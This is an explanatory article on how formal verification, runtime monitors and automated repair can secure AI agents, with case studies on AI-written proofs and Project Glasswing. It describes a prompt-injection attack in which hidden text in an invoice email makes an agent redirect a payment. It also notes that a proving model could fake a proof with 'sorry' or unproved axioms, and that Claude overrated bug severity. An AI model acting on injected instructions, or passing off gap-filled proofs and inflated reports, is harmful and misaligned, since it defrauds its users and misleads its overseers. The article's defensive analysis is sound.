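# Formal verification and automated repair as defences for AI agents: what can be proved about an agent's behaviour and what cannot

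## What a proof shows, and what an AI agent is made of

Formal verification and automated repair are two ways of making software dependable without recognising each attack as it arrives. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. Automated repair uses software to find a fault, write and test a correction, and sometimes install it. Engineers developed both for ordinary programs such as compilers and operating systems. More recently, researchers have tried to apply them to AI agents, which are language models connected to ordinary software that lets them read data and use tools to do things such as send email or move money.

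An AI agent is part conventional program, which a person can reason about line by line, and part neural network, with billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. The strength of any guarantee about the agent depends heavily on which part it covers.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a bookkeeping program needs the size of a payment, whether the money came in or went out. A programmer writes a function that returns −x if the payment x is less than zero, and x otherwise. The requirement is that the result is never negative.

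A tester tries 5, −5, 0 and a million, and gets the right result each time, but this checks only four inputs. A 64-bit integer can take 2⁶⁴ values, about 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A proof takes two lines. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x is below zero, the function returns −x, which is positive. Every integer falls under one of these cases, so the requirement holds for all of them.

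That proof is correct, but the program can still fail because the proof assumes integers have no size limit. A 64-bit integer runs from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart, and on most processors negating it returns the same negative number. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including that input. A proof attempt that models 64-bit arithmetic accurately fails at exactly that number.

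*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ to check. The property, also called the specification, states precisely what the system must or must not do. The verifier returns yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the same task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning "in environment E, the model M satisfies P".

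In the bookkeeping case, S is the function together with 64-bit arithmetic, Φ is "the result is never negative", and E is whatever code supplies x. The programmer can fix the fault in S, or can add to E the assumption that no caller ever passes the lowest number. The second option takes less work, but it makes the theorem conditional on that assumption. Theorems about agents are also conditional, according to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016): if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. So a verified system can still disappoint its owner if the assumptions are false or the requirements are the wrong ones.

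The bookkeeping requirement that the result must never be negative is the wrong one, because a function that returns 0 for every input also meets it. A better specification adds that the result must equal x or −x. No verifier would have flagged the omission, because none of its three inputs includes what the programmer wanted. Some goals may also be impossible to specify formally; Wing gives transparency and ethical behaviour as candidates.

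The environment model, by contrast, does not have to be exact. Engineers usually make it too permissive on purpose, so that it includes everything that could happen in the real world and some things that couldn't. A property that holds in every case the model allows therefore also holds in the real world. But the extra cases cause false alarms about situations that never arise, and Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic that verification becomes useless.

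### Three ways to check

In deductive proof, a person states what must be true before and after each piece of code runs, then uses rules of logic to derive the later conditions from the earlier ones. A program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Rocq (until recently called Coq), checks every step. Much of the work goes into invariants, which are facts that every operation must preserve. The method can handle infinitely many states and very detailed properties, but it needs human ingenuity, and traditionally a lot of it.

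In model checking, the engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the moves between them, and a tool such as SPIN or NuSMV automatically checks the property against every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the tool prints the sequence of moves that led to the failure. The number of states can grow too large to check. If an invoice can be received, approved, paid or disputed, ten invoices have about a million joint states and twenty have about a trillion. Tools can group states together to avoid visiting each one, but beyond some point the engineer has to simplify the model, and the result then applies to the simplified model.

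A runtime monitor is a program that checks each action against a rule during execution and can block it. It gives no information about runs that have not happened. It enforces the rule only on the current run, and only if the system can't act on the world except through the interface the monitor watches, an assumption called effect exclusivity. Monitoring has advanced further than the other approaches with language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and rated monitoring the most mature means of enforcement, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. Monitoring can also be combined with deductive proof, because a monitor is an ordinary program and one can prove that it applies its rule correctly.

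### Soundness, safety and liveness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false property as true, and complete if it never rejects a true one. In Communications of the ACM, Bertrand Meyer illustrates this with bank cards. A fraud check is sound if it catches every fraudulent purchase and complete if it never blocks an honest customer. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can be both sound and complete for any sufficiently interesting question about programs. Soundness alone is trivial, since a bank can refuse every transaction. Meyer would rather give up some completeness than miss errors, but he adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms, so in practice a verifier can't give up much completeness.

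He also points out that neither word means anything until somebody decides what counts as a violation. For example, a bank sees a refused holiday purchase as a false alarm, while the traveller sees the refusal itself as the error, because the card is supposed to work whenever there is credit on it.

Specifications come in two basic kinds. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, such as "no payment leaves before approval". A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens, such as "the company pays every approved invoice in the end". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally, treating an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite opening segment that cannot be extended to an execution in P. P is a liveness property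 if every finite sequence of states can be extended to an execution in P. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A monitor has only a finite record to check. That record can show that a safety property was breached, but never that a liveness property was, since the invoice might still get paid tomorrow. Adding a deadline of thirty days turns the requirement into a safety property, which the record on day thirty-one settles. But blocking actions cannot make the payment happen. The software newsletter Computer Things observes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so a proof of safety alone doesn't show that an agent is useful.

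### What two large proofs take for granted

Proofs of this kind exist for software that people use. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification requires. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, roughly 11 of them specific to this kernel and much of the rest spent on reusable tools. Early use of the kernel had exposed 16 defects in the implementation, and verification found another 144, many of them typing mistakes. The proof's model of the environment lets user programs change any state they have access to, so the theorem covers benign, buggy and malicious programs.

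By their own count, the seL4 developers have found no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. They also report small defects in every class of code and assumption that the proof left out.

Engineers call that remainder the trusted base, meaning everything the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to hold in the running system. The seL4 project's own list, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, which does not include timing. The 2009 proof also depended on the C compiler being correct. On some processor types, an automatic tool now checks the compiled code against the C code, so the compiler is no longer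 part of the trusted base there.

CompCert, a C compiler, closes the same gap from the other side. It has a machine-checked proof that, whenever it produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour matches or improves on one that the source program allows. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) puts the effort up to then at 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years. Other researchers tested a range of C compilers with random programs, and the early 2011 development version of CompCert was the only one in which they found no wrongly compiled code, despite about six CPU-years of searching. According to the CompCert manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms now have proofs, but assembling and linking, the last steps before a program can run, do not. The theorem also does not cover running time or memory use.

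Both proofs are about ordinary code that people wrote for a fixed purpose. An AI agent is built around a component that learned its behaviour from data, and neither proof involves a component of that kind.

### From the model's text to a payment

An AI agent might work as an office assistant that reads a company's email, looks up suppliers and pays invoices. Its model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, one word fragment at a time, and has no direct connection to the mailbox or the bank. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which passes it data, receives its requests and carries them out. The tools are the functions the harness can run to read an email, find a supplier, update a supplier's record or make a payment. Memory is whatever the harness keeps and feeds back to the model later, such as the transcript so far or a file of notes. Everything else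 is the environment, including the bank, the supplier database and anyone who can email the company.

A paper supplier emails an invoice for £4,200. The harness combines the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request to pay this week's invoices, and the email into one text, then runs the model on it. The model's output contains a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a function. In this case, the call consists of the payment tool's name, the supplier's number, the amount and the invoice reference.

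No money has moved yet, because the tool call is only text. The harness parses it, checks that the tool exists and the arguments have the right form, attaches the company's bank credentials and runs the function. The function sends a request to the bank, which transfers the money to the account in the supplier's record. The harness then adds the bank's reply to the transcript and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool call.

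So conventional code turns the model's words into actions. A proof about that code can assume that the model might output anything, much as Klein and colleagues did for user programs. Proofs about what the network itself will output are separate and much narrower.

Suppose the email also contains a message, in white letters on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and the assistant should update the account number before paying. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data an agent reads to make it act for them. It works because the model receives the company's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text. Programmers stop an older attack, in which someone enters database commands into a web form, by sending the database its commands and data through separate channels. A language model has no such separation. Its training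 may make it less likely to follow an instruction in an email, but nothing in its design prevents it from doing so.

If the model follows it, the harness receives two tool calls, one to update the supplier's record and one to pay. Both are well formed, and the assistant has permission to make them. The database stores the new number and the bank sends £4,200 to the attacker, with every conventional component working as its programmers intended.

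The company's owner might want to know four things about this assistant.

1. Can it pay an account that is not on the supplier list? The hidden instruction edits the list before the payment, so an exact version of the question has to fix whose list, and as it stood when.
2. Can it pay without a person's approval?
3. Can the email choose the payee? The assistant has to read the email to learn the amount, so the question is whether the same text can also influence where the money goes.
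4. Is the invoice genuine? That is, did the supplier really send it, for goods that the company really ordered?

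## The case for proof and automated repair over detection

The company could put a detector in front of its assistant, a program that reads each email before the model does and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Virus scanners and spam filters protect ordinary software in much the same way. Some researchers and security firms think defenders rely too heavily on detection and should shift effort to proofs that rule out whole kinds of attack and to software that repairs flaws faster than people can.

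### Why detection falls behind

A defender has to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker can use any that remain. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) draws on earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) to explain how this affects the value of extra spending by both sides. When both spend little, the defender has probably missed whichever flaw the attacker finds, so extra spending tends to help the attacker. But a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. If both sides spend enough, the defender can plausibly find them all, and from then on extra spending helps the defender.

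AI makes the search for flaws faster and cheaper. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser in twenty minutes. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) within hours, for about $2,000 each by Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the simulated multistep cyberattacks run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

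Defenders can use these tools too. UK AISI tried three ways of finding weaknesses in its own research systems. The one that took the least human effort was asking a commercially available coding agent to review private source code for security. In another, a model started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data researchers should not be able to read. In the third, a human security researcher worked with the model. Attackers can buy the same coding agent, but they usually can't give it the private code.

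Detectors are particularly vulnerable when attempts take little effort, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Suppose each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of getting past a detector. An attacker who sends 200 gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attackers can do better by studying what the detector blocked and rewording the next attempt, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Detectors that do well on a fixed set of known attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

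The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that the rates Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% across the surfaces it tested. Anthropic also published results for attackers who made between 1 and 200 attempts. UK AISI counted 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents in an exercise with the security firm Gray Swan. That count shows that attacks get through, but not how often, because the number of attempts isn't given.

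The last step in the argument is that people are slow to fix the flaws they find. Someone has to confirm each flaw, then write and test a fix, which every user has to install, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

### Fewer flaws, or flaws open for less time

One common class of flaw is the memory error, in which a program uses memory it should not, sometimes letting an attacker run their own code. Fixing one memory error leaves the others in place, whereas a proof that no input can cause one rules out the whole class, including errors nobody has found yet. Anthropic (2026) tracks its models' discoveries on a dashboard, and about two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) listed there describe memory errors. The share in software generally may well be lower, since many of the listed programs are written in C, a language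 that does little to prevent such errors.

For the office assistant, the counterpart would be a proof that its harness never pays an account outside an approved list. That guarantee would hold whatever the email contained, so it would not depend on a detector recognising the hidden instruction.

The usual objection to proof is the labour it takes, which for seL4 was 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects proofs to need much less of it with AI, because a small checking program rejects any faulty proof and the model can try again. Startups such as &Truth hope to verify in hours or days what takes experts years, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*, though somebody still has to write the specification. Proof can also find bugs that AI review misses. Category Labs says it used proof to find bugs in critical parts of the Monad blockchain that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

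Automated repair works on the other side of the problem, by shortening the time each flaw stays open. A rule from queueing theory called Little's law connects the two:

average number of flaws open = discovery rate × average time open

Suppose people find 40 serious flaws a year in a company's software, and each stays open for 60 days, from its discovery until the company installs a fix. Then an average of 40 × 60/365, or about 6.6, flaws are open at any time. Since an attacker needs only one, the table also gives the chance that at least one is open at a given moment. If discoveries occur independently and at random, that chance is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number open.

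| Case | Found per year | Days open | Average open | Chance at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 60 | 6.6 | 99.9% |
| Repair ten times faster | 40 | 6 | 0.7 | 48% |
| Proof removes three quarters of flaws | 10 | 60 | 1.6 | 81% |
| Both | 10 | 6 | 0.2 | 15% |

Repair looks better than proof here only because the example assumes that repair brings a tenfold gain and proof a fourfold one. The calculation also treats all flaws as equal. A flaw that lets a stranger log in without a password can matter more than twenty that crash a program, and the three quarters of flaws that proof removes might be the less serious ones. The calculation also ignores the chance that a fix introduces a new flaw. And it measures time from when someone finds a flaw, so it leaves out undiscovered flaws, which proof can remove but repair can't.

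It also assumes that flaws stay open for the same length of time however many people find. If AI raised discoveries tenfold, to 400 a year, the company would need to fix each flaw in 6 days to get back to 6.6 open flaws. If its team could fix only 100 a year, the backlog would grow for as long as discoveries continued at that rate.

### What Project Glasswing found, and how much of it got fixed

Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The project gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, then unreleased, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic reported that after a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding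 bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers, and fixing went much more slowly there. By 22 May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, and the count may have missed some patches. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and it concluded that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws.

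By 2 November the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities before any triage. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, many without that outside review, and had patched 629 of the flaws, about 12%.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks the results are weaker than this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's separate ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September. The dashboard total rose by 208 over roughly the same period, so the ledger is probably out of date, but the public data isn't enough to tell which number is right. VulnCheck's comparison of fixes with all 37,966 candidates is too harsh,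 because most of those have never reached a maintainer. As a share of the 5,087 reports, 217 fixes would be about 4%.

The complaint that Claude overstates severity is better founded. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels, while maintainers put 51.3% there. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to judge. Still, on either count of fixes, reports arrive much faster than maintainers can handle them, and false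 or exaggerated reports add to the work.

Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning and patching product for businesses, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

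### Organisations that can't keep up

Few organisations have staff like Anthropic's. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, employ few security specialists and struggle to install patches. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Many such companies have escaped attack because attacks took skilled labour and vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers. If AI replaces much of that labour, attacking these companies becomes worthwhile.

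Faster repair helps these organisations less than the earlier calculation suggests. Suppose the supplier takes 20 of the 60 days to write the patch and the company takes 40 to install it. If software wrote every patch instantly, about 4.4 flaws would still be open on average. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can now build an exploit from that within hours. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, but most of the businesses in the UK survey are far from able to do that.

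Deadlines for fixing flaws are also getting shorter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, because it expects other people's models to find the same flaws increasingly often. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will reach a 30-day deadline in January 2028. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Google reported that it had found an exposed server with an attacker's software for discovering flaws and turning them into attacks.

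Proof is even less feasible for a small company with old systems. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, tools may not exist for its software, using them may cost too much, and people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. Proofs also need maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the newest version of the proving tool could no longer complete the proof, and he expected the repair to take him several days.

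One answer is that these organisations don't have to do the proofs themselves. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* proposes adding verified components at the edge of existing networks and hardening shared software such as operating systems and browsers, so that one piece of work protects thousands of systems. Quartz (2026) reports that US banks with access to Mythos have already shared findings with smaller banks that don't have it.

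Suppliers can also make flaws harder to reach without finding them or proving anything about them. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) argues that cutting off unneeded code reduces the harm from every flaw in it, whereas fixing one flaw reveals nothing about the others. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, Claude found about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature that strangers could reach even when an administrator had switched it off. The maintainers' first correction left two gaps, which Claude also found. The next release cut the code reachable before login by about a fifth, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026).

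Fixing shared software is not enough, though. Users still have to install the new version, and Murphy and Stone point out that many companies also run so much software of their own that they need to invest in security themselves.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, but eventually to help defenders more if they coordinate and build software to be secure from the start. When they wrote, AI had helped defenders less than attackers, and few defenders used it to sort or fix vulnerabilities. But by June 2026, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

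Anthropic expects much the same sequence as Guo and colleagues: a dangerous interim, then what it hopes will be a permanent advantage for defenders. In June it thought many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. So far there is little sign that attackers have used the flaws Anthropic's models have found. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to the company, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks on only two. Early disclosure may have prevented attacks, or the flaws may not have been worth much to attackers.

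Advocates of proof want defenders to show that vulnerabilities are gone instead of rushing to patch the next one. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can make the necessary proofs cheap enough to do this. Rob McHenry of DARPA, the US military's research agency, has said that formal methods combined with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure, according to Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure*. Both Galois and Runtime Verification sell formal-methods work.

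Murphy and Stone object that a forecast about defenders in general is a poor guide to most companies. Such forecasts assume that defenders who face more risk will spend more on security, but Murphy and Stone expect many companies to do so only after a costly attack. They also cite Andrew Lohn (2025), who expects AI to help defenders design less vulnerable systems but also to leave them with more products to protect and more complex ones. That would weaken the optimistic half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which assumes a fixed system with a finite number of flaws. If AI adds code faster than defenders can check it, they may never reach the point where extra spending favours them.

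## Proofs of ordinary software written by AI

A proof about a real program is usually much longer than the program. seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for every line of C, and experts had to choose the invariants, the lemmas (smaller facts) to prove first, and the rule of logic to apply at each step. Few engineers can do this, so companies mostly used formal verification for small, critical programs that rarely change.

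Language models can now write many of these lines of proof, but they also write plenty of faulty ones and often fail to identify which are faulty. These failures matter less for proofs than for most of what the models write, because a separate program can check a proof.

### Why the author can be unreliable

Lean is a programming language and, like Rocq, a proof assistant. A small program called the kernel checks the proofs. To prove that 3 is odd, for example, the author has to supply a whole number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. If a model supplies 2, Lean returns an error, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. Given that error, the model tries 1, and the kernel accepts the proof. Proofs about software have many more steps, but the cycle is the same, and it can run thousands of times without human intervention.

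The earlier arithmetic about malicious emails now favours the defender. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of being correct, 200 attempts will produce at least one correct proof about 87% of the time. Failed attempts use computing time but do no other harm, as long as the kernel is sound. A sound kernel will also reject every attempted proof of a false statement, such as the claim that the bookkeeping function never returns a negative 64-bit integer.

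A person still has to check what the theorem states. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short to state even though its proof is very long. If Lean's kernel has accepted the proof, a reader only has to decide whether the Lean statement means the same as Fermat's. A valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, because people will trust it.

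The model also has to be unable to change the theorem it was asked to prove. Lean lets users mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and fill it in later, or add an axiom without proving it. Both are useful in drafts, but a model told to finish a proof could use either to "prove" anything. So the software around the model has to reject gaps and unapproved axioms, and check that the finished theorem is the one people approved.

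The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a system that tried 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved 9, for a few hundred dollars each. The full system combined a language model with a specialised prover and an evolutionary search. The researchers later found that a basic version, with only the model and Lean's error messages, could also prove all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

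### The Signal proof

Signal is a messaging app whose encryption protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved key security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its results.

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol: PQXDH, the handshake in which two people first agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing keys during the conversation. They establish four properties:

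- Handshake secrecy means that outsiders can't learn the key from the handshake.
- Authentication means that an attacker can't pose as one of the two people.
- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that later messages become private again once the thief has lost access and the two sides have exchanged new keys.

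All this holds for the machine code, the instructions that the processor runs. Signal's programmers write libsignal in Rust, and a compiler translates it into instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design used in most phones. A proof about the compiled code does not depend on the compiler being correct, but it has to deal with individual instructions, registers and memory addresses.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model began by defining in Lean what each AArch64 instruction does and how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave. People and agents then wrote specifications for libsignal's cryptography. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the machine code matches its specifications.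 Together they show that the code has the security properties, because the protocol as specified has them and the code implements that protocol.

Chaudhuri and colleagues give two kinds of proof about the protocol. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and cover every way an attacker could intercept, replay or recombine messages. Computational proofs, which are more realistic, show that an attacker with a good chance of breaking the protocol could also break one of the cryptographic building blocks it relies on. Cryptographers believe those building blocks are secure, but nobody has proved it outright.

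The one-line summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a count of "over three million" lines, while the technical report gives about 6.5 million. The report's figure is probably right, since it matches the sum of the counts Tom's Hardware gives for the two parts.

Those 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions whose correctness the kernel can't check. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read them in 130 hours, whereas the full proof would take about 16 working years. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents also audited the proofs and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the length of the specifications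 and processor definitions.

Kohli and Chaudhuri told the press that verification took four weeks. Tom's Hardware compares this with twenty years for seL4, but the seL4 figure is 20 person-years of labour, while the four weeks are calendar time. Google has not said what the project cost, so outsiders cannot compare the two properly. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, adds that earlier verification work on Signal's code made the project faster. The security company Cryspen did some of that work, helping Signal prove that part of its new Rust code never crashes in certain ways and meets some correctness goals.

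A theorem can be true and still not rule out important faults, for instance because its specification is too weak. To test for this, the DeepMind researchers took two real bugs that Signal had already fixed and put them back into an isolated copy of the code. According to ETV Bharat, the system then proved each altered version insecure, and a machine checked both proofs. UA.News reports only that verification could not succeed while the bugs were present, which is weaker evidence of insecurity because a proof attempt can also fail when the agents give up. ETV Bharat's version is probably more accurate, since it draws on DeepMind's own account. The test was small, with only two known bugs, and the agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they verified.

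### What the Signal proof leaves uncovered

The proof assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic functions work. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that they appear only as contracts, which state what each function should do without proving that its code does it. Such code is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* says that programmers optimise it heavily for each type of processor, so it rarely looks like the algorithm in the published standard.

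AI agents can also help close this gap. In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), agents built proofs for a C implementation of ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. One result is that whenever the C code accepts a signature, the mathematical definition accepts it too. This rules out coding errors that would make the code accept a forgery the definition rejects. But the result would also hold for code that rejected every signature, so it doesn't show that the code is useful. The proofs don't establish that signing ever finishes, or that ML-DSA itself is secure.

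The Signal theorem also covers only libsignal compiled for AArch64 Linux, not the versions that run on an iPhone or a Windows laptop. It doesn't cover the rest of the app either. As Tom's Hardware notes, someone could add code to the app that copies messages before encryption, and the proof probably wouldn't detect it. An attacker who stays on the phone can keep stealing new keys as the Triple Ratchet creates them. In PQXDH's published design, the check on each person's identity still relies on older cryptography that a large quantum computer could break.

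Another risk is that the 26,000 trusted lines misdescribe an AArch64 instruction, in which case the theorem may not hold for the real processor. Proofs about source code have a similar weakness, because they rely on a translator to convert the code into the proof language. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, runs a project called Signal Shot with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. The project uses a tool called Aeneas to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean. Its proofs depend on that translation being correct, and on the Rust compiler unless someone checks the compiler's output.

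### Results on other programs

Cryptography suits formal verification because its designers already write precise definitions of security. *SafeJIT* (2026) tries a different kind of program. It reports a proof of safety for a just-in-time compiler, which turns a program into machine code while the program is running. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote the code and proofs in four weeks. The proof is about 75 times as long as the C code, which would be impractical for people to write. These claims need more caution than DeepMind's, whose Lean code is public, because SafeJIT's code and proofs were not yet public when the paper appeared and an AI agent also wrote the paper.

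Benchmarks can measure how often agents fail, which is hard to judge from success stories like these. Success rates in different languages can't be compared directly, because the languages leave different amounts of work to the author. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust) send many steps to an automatic solver, and the author adds hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean and Rocq, the author usually has to spell out more of the argument.

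*ProofCoder* (2026) tested AI provers in Rocq on 200 lemmas from a software verification competition. The table gives some of the results.

| System | All 200 lemmas | Assertions (49) | Integer overflow (30) | Loop invariants (121) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM | 12% | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| COPRA | 35.5% | 47% | 27% | 33% |
| AutoRocq with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 61% | 73% | 28% |
| ProofCoder, tactic-level version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.5% | 63% | 73% | 48% |

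With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ProofCoder proved 25 more lemmas than AutoRocq, and 24 of them were about loop invariants, facts that must stay true each time a loop repeats. So the software around the model can matter a great deal. An attempt cost about 50 cents and took 12 minutes on average. Models newer than Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025, probably do better, since *ProofCoder* found that AutoRocq gained substantially from a stronger model.

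Verifying a whole program is harder than these rates suggest, because the agent has to prove every necessary lemma. If a program needed ten lemmas and the agent had an independent 55.5% chance of proving each, it would prove all ten about 0.3% of the time. Real agents can retry a lemma they fail to prove or split it up, so their chances are better.

### How much software could follow

Chaudhuri and colleagues think AI can make formal verification practical for real-world systems. They also report that most of their effort went into specifications, and that once proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. Most business software has no equivalent of Signal's definitions of secrecy, and its owners may disagree about what it should do.

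Code that depends on outside services is harder to specify, but it can still be proved to meet its requirements. In *FCP* (2026), language models wrote code for several tasks, including retrying a failed payment. Every requirement on the retry code, except one that conflicted with another, was proved for every amount and every possible sequence of replies from the payment service. Proofs can therefore cover a service that fails or returns unexpected replies, but they can't show that the money has moved when the service reports that it has.

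*FCP* also shows what proof adds to extensive testing. Of 1,535 requirements that had passed a bounded check of up to millions of calls, 1,517 had full proofs. Proof also exposed a planted bug that the bounded check had missed because the bug took six calls to appear. But these results come only from eight tasks whose code suited the translator. The translator still rejected 19 of 322 cases, which used features such as rounding decimal numbers. In a gift-card task, two formalisations contained the same misreading of the requirements, and the models' code still passed the proof.

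Software also changes after someone proves it correct. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a theorem that turned out to be false because of how the author had represented the data. To fix it, he had to replace the data type and rework the whole formalisation. A new business requirement can force similar rework. Agents may currently be poorly suited to this. In *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark for Verus, they mostly filled in proofs and added lemmas, and rarely reorganised existing code. Their proofs were also more repetitive than the human-written references, and 30% of their lines were assertions (explicit statements of intermediate facts), against 24% in the references. This may make later changes harder, though repetition can also make a proof easier to follow.

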